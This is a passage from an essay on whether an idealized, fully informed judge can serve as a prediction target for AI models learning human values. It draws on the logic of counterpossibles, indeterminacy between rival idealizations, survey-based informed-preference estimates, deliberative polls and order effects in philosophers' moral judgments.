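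About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and a similar share thought the final graph was fair even if their own value wasn't voted the wisest. On abortion, values from women who had sought such advice themselves often ranked highest, although nobody had designated these women as experts. This is encouraging because it suggests that people can recognize relevant experience in others. Because the target consists of actual judgments, a developer can also compare a model's predictions with them, an advantage that none of the other proposals can fully match.

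But the participants supplied their present opinions about wisdom, and they may all share the same blind spot. The interviewer could also have influenced them while helping them put their values into words. And to decide which of two people is wiser, each participant has to rely on some idea of what a wiser person is like. The method therefore still uses a version of the fully informed judge, though she is only one step wiser than the person making the choice. A developer who follows the arrows beyond the comparisons that participants made relies on a more idealized judge. For example, some people may think B wiser than A, and others may think C wiser than B, without anyone having compared A with C.

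The result of those votes can depend on how many participants have read the novel in Carlsmith's example. Suppose the question is whether someone who moves from altruism to egoism has become wiser, and everyone who has read the novel says yes while everyone else says no. If 300 of the 500 participants have read it, egoism wins by 100 votes, and if only 200 have, it loses by 100. It would make sense to count only the readers' votes if the book had taught them something, or only the others' if it had misled them.

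## Whether an impossible or underdescribed judge has a verdict

When 500 people vote on egoism, their votes determine the result, whether or not they have read the novel. A fully informed judge casts no actual vote, so any fact about what she would say depends on whether the counterfactual "if there were such a judge, she would approve" is true. That counterfactual may not settle her verdict if she is impossible, and Baker argued that an agent who is both omniscient and perfectly rational is impossible. It may also fail to settle her verdict if she is possible but several quite different people fit her description and disagree.

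### When the judge is impossible

On the standard account of Lewis and Stalnaker, it is true that the judge would approve if she approves in all the closest worlds that contain her. If no possible world contains her, there is no world in which she fails to approve, so it is true that she would approve, and by the same reasoning that she would disapprove. Philosophers call a counterfactual with an impossible "if" clause a counterpossible, and on this account every counterpossible is trivially true.

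A theory on which acts are right if an impossible judge would approve of them therefore makes every act right, including torture. A model would never be wrong about her verdicts, whether it always predicted approval, always predicted disapproval, or tossed a coin. Training could not improve its predictions, because training works by reducing errors.

Asking for a probability doesn't help, as Williamson shows in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*. If A guarantees B, the probability of B given A should be 1. An impossible judge J guarantees everything, so we would need both

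$$P(\text{approve}\mid J)=1 \quad\text{and}\quad P(\text{disapprove}\mid J)=1.$$

An impossible condition logically entails both that the judge would approve and that she wouldn't, so each would have probability 1. Those two probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so standard probability theory doesn't allow a probability given an impossible condition. A cautious-sounding forecast such as "There is a 70% chance that she would approve" therefore has no definite meaning until someone replaces her with a judge who could exist.

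The result applies only if the judge is impossible in the strictest sense. Williamson's example is "If thinking had never occurred, science would have flourished". We know for certain that thinking has occurred, but the universe could have been lifeless, so this is an ordinary counterfactual, and it is false. Similarly, no human brain could hold the memories of forty lives, but that doesn't make a judge who remembers them impossible in this sense. Baker's argument, if sound, does show that his agent is impossible in this sense.

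### Why anyone accepts the result

Williamson defends the standard account, although it implies that if whales were fish they would behave differently, and also that they would behave exactly as they do. His main argument, in outline, is this:

1. Whether B would be true if A were depends only on the possible worlds where A is true, and on which of those are also worlds where B is true.
2. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, whatever B is. So all counterfactuals that begin with an impossible A are true together or false together.
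3. One of them is "if A were true, A would be true", which is surely true.
4. So they are all true.

He compares them with statements about things that don't exist. "Every unicorn is gentle" and "every unicorn is a fish" are both true because there are no unicorns to be counterexamples. Both sound odd, but logicians accept them.

Mathematicians also seem to rely on such counterfactuals. Suppose p were the largest prime. Multiply all the whole numbers from 1 to p and add 1. No prime up to p divides the result, so it would be prime. But it would also be larger than p, the largest prime, so it would not be prime. The proof works only if both counterfactuals are true, and because their conclusions conflict, there is no largest prime. Baker's argument has the same form, since a perfectly rational and omniscient agent would be both able and unable to deliberate.

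Williamson explains our resistance by a rule of thumb we use to assess counterfactuals. We suppose that the "if" clause is true, work out what follows, and reject whatever conflicts with that. This is reliable when the clause is possible. When it is impossible, contradictory conclusions follow, and we accept whichever we reach first. For example, it seems false that if 289 were divisible by 3, 290 would be too, because the number after a multiple of 3 is never a multiple of 3. But 288 is divisible by 3, so if 289 were as well, their difference, 1, would be too, and so would every whole number, including 290. Most of us reject the conditional before reaching this second conclusion, because it takes a little longer to work out.

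The same thing could happen when people or models say what an impossible judge would think. They may answer confidently only because one conclusion was easier to reach than its opposite. *Does Williamson's Suppositional Heuristic Have a Problem with Counterpossibles?* (2026) explains Williamson's more general warning that the false results of such a rule feel as intuitive as the true ones, so a theory that fits people's intuitions may be fitting errors. A model trained on people's opinions about an impossible judge may be fitting errors too.

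### Adding impossible worlds

The rival account gives up the restriction to possible worlds. Nolan (1997), in *Impossible Worlds*, points out that people often reason sensibly about theories they think couldn't be true. He thinks the metaphysical systems of Leibniz and Spinoza are both necessarily false, but that it would be absurd for a historian to be unable to tell them apart. Someone who accepts Baker's argument can likewise say that an omniscient and perfectly rational agent would know what was in the thirsty person's glass, and deny that the agent would mistake it for water.

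To allow for this, Nolan adds impossible worlds, which are ways things could not have been, and asks what happens in the closest of them. *Williamson on Counterpossibles* (Berto, French and colleagues, 2017) defends an account of this kind. One of its examples, from Nolan, is the claim that if Thomas Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in the mountains of South America would have cared. The standard account makes this claim true because squaring the circle is impossible. On the paper's account it can be false, because the children don't care in the closest impossible worlds where Hobbes succeeds.

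They also doubt that Williamson's rule of thumb explains our intuitions. If it were both raining and not raining, would it be Tuesday? It seems false that it would be and also false that it wouldn't. Under the rule, we reject one answer after accepting the other, so it can't explain why we reject both. This is a good objection to the rule as a complete explanation, though Williamson could say that both intuitions are mistaken.

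But impossible worlds alone don't determine the judge's verdict. These worlds need not obey any logic, so she approves of closing the religious school in some, disapproves in others, does both in others, and neither in the rest. The rival account therefore needs a way to determine which worlds are closest. Williamson reports one attempt by Brogaard and Salerno, who first count the sentences in each world that contradict the relevant background facts. He objects that counting is unlikely to help when the worlds contain infinitely many sentences.

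For Berto and colleagues, the context determines which facts we hold fixed. They cite Lewis's example of Julius Caesar commanding in the Korean War. He would have used the atom bomb if we hold fixed the weapons of the 1950s, but catapults if we hold fixed those of his own army. In a proof about primes we hold ordinary arithmetic fixed, so Berto and colleagues can accept the mathematicians' counterfactuals too.

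Often it doesn't matter exactly what we hold fixed. Nolan thinks most of the closest impossible worlds are well behaved apart from an isolated fault. If he proved that π was a fraction and became rich as a result, he would own more than five dollars, because a fault in mathematics wouldn't spread to ordinary facts about money. In the same way, a contradiction in what a judge knows about her own choices wouldn't make bleach safe to drink, so it seems she would want the thirsty person to put the glass down. But a possible judge who knows what is in the glass would want that too, so we don't need the impossible judge to reach this verdict.

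The fault matters much more if the judge is impossible because she fully adopts both a devout outlook and an unbelieving one. She wants to keep the school if we hold her faith fixed, and to close it if we hold her unbelief fixed. If we hold both fixed, perhaps she wants both, just as it seems true that if it were raining and not raining, it would be raining, and also that it wouldn't be. To get one verdict, a defender of the rival account has to say which outlook takes priority and what still follows from it, which amounts to specifying an idealization procedure.

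### Ties between possible judges

A judge who could exist may still lack a verdict. Philosophers often illustrate this problem by asking whether the composers Georges Bizet, who was French, and Giuseppe Verdi, who was Italian, would both have been French or both Italian if they had been compatriots. *What If Bizet and Verdi had Been Compatriots?* explains that there seems to be no good reason to count a world where both are French as closer to ours than a world where both are Italian, or the reverse. Lewis accepts the tie, so on his view it is false that both would have been French and false that both would have been Italian, but true that they would have been either both French or both Italian.

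Stalnaker's theory requires a single closest world. For any possible "if" clause A and any B, this makes one of the following true:

> If A were true, B would be true.
>
> If A were true, B would be false.

This principle, called conditional excluded middle, has the odd consequence that there is a fact about how a coin would have landed even if nobody flips it. Todd, Rabern and Schwarz note in *Illusions of Commutativity* that the principle has recently become more popular because of how people talk. Denying that the coin would have landed heads if flipped sounds the same as saying that it would not have landed heads. Williamson objects that, if the principle were true, a forecaster given a complete description of a world where nobody tosses a fair coin would have to be certain either that it would have landed heads or that it would have landed tails, and neither certainty is reasonable.

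According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Constraints on Similarity*, Stalnaker replies by treating ties for closest world as a kind of vagueness, like that of a patch whose color is neither clearly red nor clearly not red. He uses a theory from Bas van Fraassen that considers every acceptable way of choosing one closest world. A claim is true if it is true on all of these choices, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither true nor false.

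Under this rule, "she would approve" is true of a fully informed judge only if she approves on every acceptable way of specifying her. If she has to approve or disapprove, then "she would approve or she would disapprove" is true on every specification, even when neither half is true on all of them. This may be why people feel that there must be an answer, since any particular judge would give one, though they might not all give the same one.

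Lewis would agree with Stalnaker that "she would approve" is true only if all the judges approve. When the judges disagree, Lewis calls the claim false, while Stalnaker says it is neither true nor false. On Lewis's view, if half the judges approve, "she would approve" and "she would disapprove" both have zero chance of being true. A model that answers 50% is forecasting something else, such as whether a judge picked at random would approve.

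Neither of them takes the option that *Ordering Semantics* attributes to John Pollock, who allowed worlds to be incomparable, so that neither is closer and they aren't tied either. This option has a clear advantage in a theory of judges. Suppose a judge who favors the school and one who opposes it are exactly tied, and we then learn that the first needed one hour less of study to become fully informed. If that makes her slightly closer to the actual person, it breaks the tie, and her view of the school becomes the correct one. It would be more sensible to say that the two judges were incomparable all along.

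### An outlook that fits more than one ideal

A person's views about what matters and about which changes would improve her don't always settle which idealization of her is the right one, because an idealization has to cover situations she has never considered. For example, a woman may have always kept her promises and always helped her friends, and never had to choose between them. An ideal version of her who puts promises first fits everything she has done and thought so far, and so does one who puts friends first.

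If we presented her with a conflict to see what she would do, her choice might depend on which friend was in trouble or what she had been reading that morning. Nothing in her present outlook determines which occasion would reveal her ideal self.

*Whose expected value?*, a discussion of how effective altruists reason, concludes that if people's estimates are about what an ideal reasoner would believe, and there is no single best way to reflect, then those estimates are indeterminate. It suggests that this could push people towards cluelessness, the view that we have no idea which of our actions are better.

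That seems right about some questions but not all. Suppose a person's outlook leaves ten independent yes-or-no matters open, such as whether promises come before friends. There are then 2^10, or 1,024, ways to complete it. A question that depends on two of those matters requires checking only four combinations. A question that depends on none of them, such as whether a thirsty person should drink bleach, gets the same answer from all 1,024 ideal selves.

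### Three judges and five questions

To separate the two kinds of question, suppose we idealize one resident of the town in three ways. The Reader learns every relevant fact but otherwise keeps her character. The Visitor learns the same facts and spends a year living with each of the people affected. The Debater learns them and then argues with other informed people until nobody has anything new to say. Each judge scores an act from −10 to 10, and a positive score means she approves.

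| Act | Reader | Visitor | Debater | Determinate verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn a stranger that a glass holds bleach | 10 | 9 | 10 | Approve |
| Falsify a water plant's safety readings to save money | −9 | −10 | −8 | Disapprove |
| Miss a friend's party to take an injured stranger to hospital | 2 | 7 | 5 | Approve |
| Close the religious school | 8 | −2 | −3 | None |
| Tell a dying man, falsely, that his son has forgiven him | −6 | 5 | 4 | None |

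If s_i(x) is judge i's score for act x, the verdict is determinate when

$$\min_i s_i(x)>0 \quad\text{or}\quad \max_i s_i(x)<0.$$

A verdict can be determinate even if the judges disagree about how good an act is. The Reader only just approves of missing the party, while the Visitor strongly approves, but the verdict is determinate because both approve.

The average score for each of the last two acts is 1, so averaging would mean closing the school and telling the lie. A majority vote would mean telling the lie but keeping the school open. As with the parliament of possible selves, the result depends on the rule for combining the judges' verdicts.

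A model should therefore give a plain answer about the first three acts. On the other two, it could abstain or report the spread of verdicts. For the school, it might report that someone who only learned the facts would favor closing it, while someone who had also lived with both families or argued the matter through would oppose closing it. Reporting the spread is usually better because it shows people what the answer depends on. Abstaining makes more sense when another program will act on the output and can't handle disagreement.

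Even a well-explained spread of verdicts doesn't settle what the town should do. *Indeterminate Oughts*, by J. Robert G. Williams, distinguishes cases where people don't know what they ought to do from cases where it is indeterminate what they ought to do. If it is indeterminate whether the town ought to close the school, the town still needs guidance, because it has to either close the school or keep it open. A more accurate forecast of the judges won't help, so the town may need a fair way to decide, such as a vote.

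A model will also be unsure what each judge would say, and a single percentage doesn't distinguish this uncertainty from disagreement among the judges. Suppose the model gives the Reader a 95% chance of approving of the school closure, the Visitor 5% and the Debater 10%. The average is about 37%. Now suppose the town is considering a new water treatment that all three judges would approve of if it is safe and reject otherwise, and the chance that it is safe is also 37%. A safety trial could settle the question about the treatment, but not the one about the school.

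The model could instead forecast whether the judges will all approve, all disapprove or split. For the treatment, the chances are 37%, 63% and zero. For the school, if we treat the three forecasts as independent, the chance that all the judges approve is 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.10, or about 0.5%. The chance that they all disapprove is 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 4%, which leaves about 95% for a split.

These forecasts have a definite target only once someone decides which judges to include. Adding a judge can remove a determinate verdict but can never create one. If we included a judge whose values came from a blow to the head and who approved of falsifying the readings, the judges would no longer all disapprove. If we left out the Reader, the verdict on closing the school would become determinate. We can reasonably exclude a judge because of how she came to hold her views, but if we exclude her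 because we dislike her answer, agreement among the remaining judges isn't evidence for ours.

### A limit instead of a final judge

If no judge could know everything, we can still imagine a series of possible judges who each know more than the one before. Call them J₁, J₂, J₃ and so on, and suppose that for every relevant fact, the judges all know it from some point in the series onwards. We can then say that the ideal verdict is approval if there is some number N such that

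$$J_n \text{ approves for every } n \ge N.$$

This definition never mentions a judge who knows everything, so it doesn't matter whether she could exist.

Lewis used a similar idea for counterfactuals that have no closest world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example of a line exactly one inch long. There is no closest world where the line is longer than an inch, because however slightly we lengthen it, we could have lengthened it less. Lewis called a counterfactual true if some world where both parts are true is closer than any world where the first part is true and the second false. So it is true that if the line were longer than an inch, it would be shorter than two inches, because a world where it measures an inch and a half is closer than any where it measures two inches or more.

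Now suppose that successive judges give an act these scores:

$$7,\quad 6.5,\quad 6.25,\quad 6.125,\quad \dots$$

Each score is half as far from 6 as the one before, so the limit is 6. There is no last judge, and none of the judges gives a score of exactly 6, but they all approve, so the ideal verdict is approval. In another series, each new body of evidence reverses the judge's opinion:

$$5,\quad -5,\quad 5,\quad -5,\quad \dots$$

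This series has no limit, so there is no ideal verdict. A limit of zero would instead mean that the judges were approaching indifference.

The limit of the judges' verdicts could differ from the verdict of the omniscient judge that the series was meant to replace. Every relevant fact becomes known at some point in the series, but no judge knows them all. Since every judge still has something to learn, they might all approve of further inquiry, whereas an omniscient judge would see no point in it. Using the limit doesn't help the filmgoer who needs to look up the session times, though, because the judges might learn those early on and then see no point in looking them up.

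The definition also doesn't specify which series to use. If the judges read the sacred text first, their scores for keeping the school might approach 6, and if they read the critical history first, the scores might approach −4. Both limits exist, but they give opposite verdicts. The verdict is determinate only if every acceptable series leads to the same one.

Nobody can follow an infinite series, so in practice someone has to decide when to stop. Stalnaker similarly said of the line that differences in length below some threshold, perhaps a millimeter, no longer matter to us. A developer might stop once a new judge changes the score by less than 0.1. That works for the series that approaches 6, but small changes can add up. Suppose the first judge gives a score of −3 and later judges raise it by 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The change first falls below 0.1 when a judge adds 1/11. The score is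 then about −0.98, so the developer records disapproval, but twenty judges later it would be positive.

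## Whether better informed people come to agree

Those scores were made up, and real people's opinions might settle much sooner, or never. The limit of a series of better informed judges is a usable prediction target only if their verdicts settle on the same answer whatever the judges learned first. Political scientists have looked for evidence of this in surveys and organized discussions, and experimental philosophers have changed the order in which people read moral dilemmas. Nobody in these studies was close to fully informed, but the studies show how opinions move when people learn or think a little more.

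### Estimating an informed public from a survey

An ordinary survey includes some people who are fairly well informed about politics. Political scientists use their answers to estimate "enlightened preferences", the opinions the whole public would hold if everyone knew as much as they do. Bryan Caplan describes the method on Econlib (2008). Researchers test people's knowledge with questions such as how many senators each state has. They also ask which policies people favor and record their income, sex, race, party and so on.

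Suppose the question is whether cities should charge drivers to enter the center. Let k be a person's score on the knowledge test, from 0 to 1, and let r be 1 for people who live in the countryside and 0 for people who live in a city. A simplified calculation goes like this.

1. Fit an equation to the answers. Suppose the best fit is

$$P(\text{support}) = 0.40 + 0.30k + 0.10r - 0.50kr.$$

As knowledge rises from 0 to 1, support rises from 40% to 70% in the city and falls from 50% to 30% in the country.

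2. Work out present support. If city people score 0.5 on average and country people 0.3, support is 55% in the city and 44% in the country. With equal numbers of each, that makes 49.5% overall.

3. Set everyone's k to 1 and leave everything else about them unchanged. Support becomes 70% in the city and 30% in the country, or 50% overall.

4. Subtract. The "information effect" is half a percentage point.

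Real studies include many more background variables than this small example and usually fit a curve that keeps the probabilities between 0 and 1. In the example, information barely changes the overall result, but the gap between city and country grows from 11 points to 40. So researchers can have a definite estimate of what an informed public would say even if that public would disagree more than the present one does.

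In a 1996 study, which he later summarized in *How smart is the American voter?*, Larry Bartels applied the method to the six American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. On average, a voter's probability of choosing a candidate differed by about ten percentage points from the estimate for a fully informed voter of the same background. Many of these differences canceled out across the electorate, but incumbents still did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democrats almost two. Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, used policy questions from the 1988 and 1992 American National Election Studies and found that on some issues ignorance can make the public look more progressive than it would if informed, and on others more conservative.

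These estimates rest on the assumption that an uninformed person would come to think like an informed person of the same background. Write x for the background, Y for a person's present opinion and Y₁ for the opinion they would hold if they had a perfect score. The assumption is that, on average,

$$E[Y_1 \mid x,\ k \text{ low}] = E[Y \mid x,\ k=1].$$

The survey supplies the right-hand side, but nobody has observed the left-hand side. Suppose that country people who follow politics closely tend to own businesses that rely on deliveries to the city. They would oppose the charge because of their businesses, but researchers using the equation would attribute their opposition to their knowledge. Researchers can add business ownership to the equation only if the survey included a question about it.

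A good fit doesn't remove this worry. The guide *Modeling information effects in R with the informationeffects package* distinguishes this sort of counterfactual modeling from straightforward prediction. An equation could predict everybody's present answers perfectly and still be wrong about what they would think if they learned more. On Econlib, Caplan discusses a response to Althaus by the political scientist Robert Erikson, who was respectful but unconvinced. Erikson noted that on economic issues, Althaus's fully informed electorate favors free markets more and government services less. That could be an effect of knowledge, or of whatever leads some people to acquire it.

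"Fully informed" also means much less here than it does for Railton. It means a top score on a quiz that mostly covers facts about government with no direct bearing on whether to charge drivers. Researchers use the quiz because people who know such facts tend to know other things too. In a passage quoted in Althaus's book *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, Jane Mansbridge asks for far more. Her informed people would have the hindsight that comes from living out the consequences of each choice before making it. No survey has interviewed anyone with that kind of hindsight, which resembles what Sobel's judge gains by living one life after another.

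The estimated effect of information can also change over time. In *Do We Live in a "Post-Truth" Era?*, Ahlstrom-Vij compared actual preferences with estimated informed preferences in American election-year surveys from 2004 to 2016. The gap shrank on immigration, same-sex adoption and gun laws. Ahlstrom-Vij takes this as support for the idea that facts now matter less to people's opinions. The gap would close if uninformed people learned more or if informed people started to answer like everyone else.

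Cardiff University's *How to vote well* links to an online tool that estimates how an individual British voter would vote if fully informed, and recommends it to people who find informing themselves too difficult. The tool bases its estimate on how demographic facts and test scores correlate with votes in a large survey. It therefore describes the average person with a given demographic profile, so two neighbors with the same profile get the same informed vote even if one cares most about animals and the other about taxes.

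### A weekend in Dallas

A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of the public before and after trying to inform them. Between the surveys, the organizers give participants briefing papers with arguments on both sides, and have them discuss the issues in small groups and question experts who disagree.

In September 2019, 526 registered voters spent a long weekend in Dallas at an event called America in One Room, and all but three of them finished it. Another 844 voters did not attend but answered the same questions at about the same times. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) focused on 26 proposals that sharply divided the parties. On each proposal, at least 15% of Democrats had started at one end of a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor) and at least 15% of Republicans at the other, and most of each party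 was on the same side of the scale as its extreme members.

The parties' average answers moved significantly closer on 20 of the 26 proposals, while the control group's answers hardly changed. The movements varied considerably, as the averages for four proposals show.

| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
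| Continue protecting immigrants brought to the US illegally as children | 8.74 → 9.25 | 4.64 → 6.11 | 4.10 → 3.14 |
| Require zero carbon emissions from cars, trucks and buses | 6.91 → 6.09 | 3.25 → 3.15 | 3.66 → 2.94 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.08 → 7.94 | 3.49 → 2.96 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

On refugees, the Democrats became more extreme, but the Republicans moved further in the same direction. The share of Republicans who wanted to admit fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%. On vehicle emissions, most of the movement was among Democrats. The gap on the Green New Deal grew slightly, but the change was not statistically significant.

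These are large changes for one weekend, and they count against the idea that partisans only become more set in their views when they hear the other side. But Fishkin and colleagues report that in earlier deliberative polls where the parts of the process were tested separately, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. If information alone has so little effect, the differences that Bartels and Althaus estimated from surveys may come partly from something else about informed people. A defender of those estimates could answer that reading a briefing paper doesn't have the same effect as following the news for years.

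The organizers tried to limit social pressure. Participants gave their final opinions in confidential questionnaires, no group voted or had to reach a consensus, and the moderators were trained to hide their own views. These precautions made it easier to disagree with the group, but everyone in Dallas still read the same papers and heard the same experts. If the papers had left out a good argument, most groups would probably have missed it and could have moved together towards a mistake. Repeating the event with papers written independently by a different team would help show how much of the change in opinion came from the original papers.

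*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) followed up with the participants ten months later. It combined each person's answers on the 26 proposals into a single score from liberal to conservative. These scores had moved much of the way back toward their starting points, and most of the remaining change disappeared in a comparison with the control group. Fishkin and colleagues don't think this matters for public consultation, which aims to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh.

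That is a reasonable view of consultation, but it leaves a problem for anyone who wants to predict people's informed opinions. The participants' answers at the end of the weekend deserve more weight if they later forgot the arguments, but their later answers deserve more if they had gone along with agreeable company and reconsidered at home. We can't tell from the scores alone which happened.

The weekend still had some effect a year later, when participants favored Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to greater political engagement. For example, participants followed the campaign more closely, and more of them knew which party controlled each house of Congress. Organizers of a later event for Pennsylvania voters again reported less polarization (Stanford CDDRL, *Pennsylvania Voters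 Bridge Deep Political Divides, Reduce Polarization*).

### Who else was in the room

Asking people the same question twice can make them seem to agree more, even if they have learned nothing in between. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, found this in the control groups of two online deliberative polls, a 2022 poll on rules for virtual worlds with 6,342 respondents and a 2023 poll on generative AI with 1,529. The variance of the control groups' answers consistently fell between the first survey and the second. Among the people who deliberated, it fell on some questions and rose on others. Goyal and colleagues also cite a review of eighty papers on deliberation and polarization, which split roughly evenly between those that found polarization increased and those that found it decreased.

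Variance doesn't reveal who changed places with whom. Suppose four people rate a proposal 2, 4, 6 and 8, and after a discussion their ratings are 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 and 6.5. Everyone has moved halfway to the average, and the order is the same as before. If the new ratings were instead 5.5, 3.5, 6.5 and 4.5, the group would be exactly as close together, but some people would have overtaken others. Kendall's τ measures the difference. It compares every pair of people and counts the pairs that keep their order (C) and those that reverse it (D):

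$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

In the first discussion all six pairs keep their order, so τ is 1. In the second, three keep it and three reverse, so τ is 0.

Deliberation lowered τ relative to the control group on 97% of the questions in the 2022 poll and 93% in the 2023 poll. Goyal and colleagues suggest that participants were reconsidering their views, not just drifting towards the middle. That is plausible, but people would also change places if their discussion groups pulled them in different directions.

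A third event offers some evidence that groups do this. In 2021, 617 people connected with American colleges discussed political and climate reforms in 116 small groups. Goyal and colleagues had a language model rate 6,232 of their statements. Groups whose members voiced more support for a proposal moved further towards it, even after adjusting for their starting opinions. This link also held, slightly less strongly, among members who never spoke about the proposal. It was stronger in groups that gave better justifications, but not in groups that brought up more new points.

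Well-justified statements were associated with larger changes, which is encouraging. But the organizers assign people to groups at random, so if hearing support makes people more supportive, a participant's opinion after deliberating depends partly on who else was in her group. She would then have a range of possible considered opinions, one for each group she might have joined. Goyal and colleagues caution that their analysis can't establish causes. People may have voiced support because their minds were already changing.

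Social pressure is the more familiar worry. Sunstein (2000) quotes a warning that as a group becomes more extreme, its members grow reluctant to mention information that contradicts the emerging consensus. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022) looked for such effects in 2,601 group-issue pairs from 21 deliberative polls. They checked whether members became more alike, whether the group moved towards the nearer extreme, and whether it moved towards the views of its male, richer or better educated members. None of these changes was strong or routine.

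This is good evidence that careful organizers can keep conformity in check. It isn't evidence that the participants moved towards the opinions they would hold with unlimited information and reflection. Luskin and colleagues measure how appropriate an opinion A is for a person by its closeness to that fully considered opinion, A*, on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$1-|A-A^*|$$

They acknowledge that nobody ever knows A*, but simply assume that it exists. If, even after unlimited discussion, a person's opinions would depend on which group she joined, there is no single A* to measure from.

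### Philosophers and runaway boxcars

Voters may be easy to sway because they have seldom thought hard about the questions. Professional philosophers have thought about some moral dilemmas for years, so we might expect their judgments to be steadier.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested this with pairs of familiar cases. In Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless somebody diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push a man with a heavy backpack in front of the boxcar. Among philosophers who read Push first, 73% rated the two acts equally good or bad, compared with 54% of those who read Switch first. The order of the cases affected philosophers about as much as it affected other people.

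Order also affected whether the philosophers endorsed a general principle, the doctrine of double effect. According to this doctrine, killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. Sixty-two percent of the philosophers who had read Switch first endorsed it, compared with 46% of those who had read Push first.

In a larger 2015 study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made that half wait at least 15 seconds before answering. Instead of Push, some participants read Drop, in which a lever opens a trapdoor and drops the man in front of the boxcar.

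Of the people who read Push and Switch, 45% rated them the same when Push came first and 24% when Switch did. The order affected philosophers no less than other people. It also affected people no less if they were familiar with the cases, claimed expertise or reported having had a stable opinion beforehand. Among 99 professors who specialized in ethics, 56% gave equal ratings when Switch came second and 26% when it came first. Telling people to reflect made them take about twice as long but didn't reduce the effect.

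Wording also affected participants' answers. They chose between a program that would certainly save some of the people threatened by a disaster and one that might save everyone or no one. Among philosophers, 79% preferred the risky program when the first case they read described the results as deaths, compared with 32% when it described the same results as lives saved.

A model trained on philosophers' careful answers would therefore learn some effects of order and wording along with their moral views. But these experiments are weaker evidence about the limit of inquiry than they may seem. The people told to reflect typically spent about a minute and a half on the first boxcar case, which is very little compared with a year of study. Also, people who rate Switch after reading Push have information that people who rate Switch first don't have.

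For the limit, we need to know whether order still matters once everyone has read the same cases. The question about double effect is a better test of this because it came after both boxcar cases. In 2015, 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine when Switch came first and 62% when it came second, which is not a significant difference. The 2012 result therefore did not replicate, although the 2015 study had too few participants in closely matching conditions to rule it out. The effect of wording also shrank when people had just read a similar case with the opposite wording. Perhaps they noticed that the wording shouldn't matter, or perhaps they only wanted to be consistent with their previous answer.

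Other findings are similarly mixed. Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five kinds of framing on moral philosophers and laypeople in a preregistered experiment. The overall effect was smaller among philosophers, but not significantly so. By a strict standard, only one of the five affected philosophers, which was whether a choice involving risk was described in terms of lives saved or deaths. Laypeople also gave different answers about diverting a shark from five swimmers to a fisherman, depending on whether the question mentioned the five being saved or the fisherman being killed. Wiegmann later said that the shark result would not stay significant after a correction for testing several effects, though he would bet that it would replicate.

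Kauppinen argues in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?* that such experiments test the wrong skill. Philosophers normally consider a case alongside related cases and theories, and they revise their first reaction when colleagues criticize it. This describes their work fairly, and nobody has tested the effect of years of criticism in a comparable experiment. But if this process removes order effects, it is surprising that specialists who said they already had stable opinions still showed these effects.

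*Reflection-Philosophy Order Effects and Correlations Across Samples* (Byrd 2025) varied whether people took a test of reflective reasoning before or after considering ten philosophical thought experiments. The participants came from four sources, including a university and several online panels. More reflective people tended to answer some of the thought experiments differently. But taking the reflection test first didn't change people's answers, whereas considering the thought experiments first improved their test scores. So the correlation alone doesn't show that unreflective people would come to share reflective people's opinions if they started to reflect. The same problem weakens the survey estimates, which also compare different people rather than measure how people change. A short test may also be too weak a prompt to change anyone's mind about philosophy.

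### Disagreements that facts could settle

A group's final ratings aren't enough to tell why its members agree or disagree. Members whose opinions converge may have learned the same facts or come to care about the same things, while those who still disagree may have too little information or different values.

Suppose Ana and Ben both oppose paying people to donate a kidney. They think payment would put off volunteers and has only a 10% chance of increasing the supply. Ana has a slight moral objection to the trade in organs, and Ben has a strong one. If p is the chance that payment increases the supply, Ana scores the policy as 10p − 2 and Ben scores it as 10p − 9, where 2 and 9 are the strengths of their objections.

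| Chance that payment works | Ana's score | Ben's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 | −8 | Both oppose |
| 80% | 6 | −1 | They disagree |
| 95% | 7.5 | 0.5 | Both support |

The two people have the same information at every stage, and their values never change. They agree at first, despite having different values, because both think the policy would fail. With better evidence, the difference in values leads them to disagree, and with still better evidence it stops mattering again. An interviewer who spoke to them only at the first stage would expect informed people to oppose payment, but one who spoke to them only at the second would expect informed people to disagree.

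If Ben's objection had a strength of 12, his score would be negative even if payment were certain to work, and no evidence about the supply of kidneys would lead him and Ana to agree. With an 80% chance that payment works, a Ben with an objection of 9 and a Ben with an objection of 12 would give the same answer to a survey that asked only whether they supported payment. An interviewer could tell them apart by asking what they would think if payment were certain to work. Neither would need to become better informed to answer, although people can be wrong about how they would react.

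The same kind of question could make a deliberative poll more informative. Before a discussion of vehicle emissions, the organizers could ask participants whether they would support a strict rule if it cost drivers very little, and whether they would if it cost drivers a lot. If Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers to both questions, better information about costs should bring them together. If their answers differed even when they assumed the same cost, they would disagree about something else, such as how much climate change matters or whether the government should tell people what to drive. Facts could still change some of those opinions, but a study that found agreement about costs would give no reason to expect them to change.

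## What a model learns when the judge's verdicts are never observed

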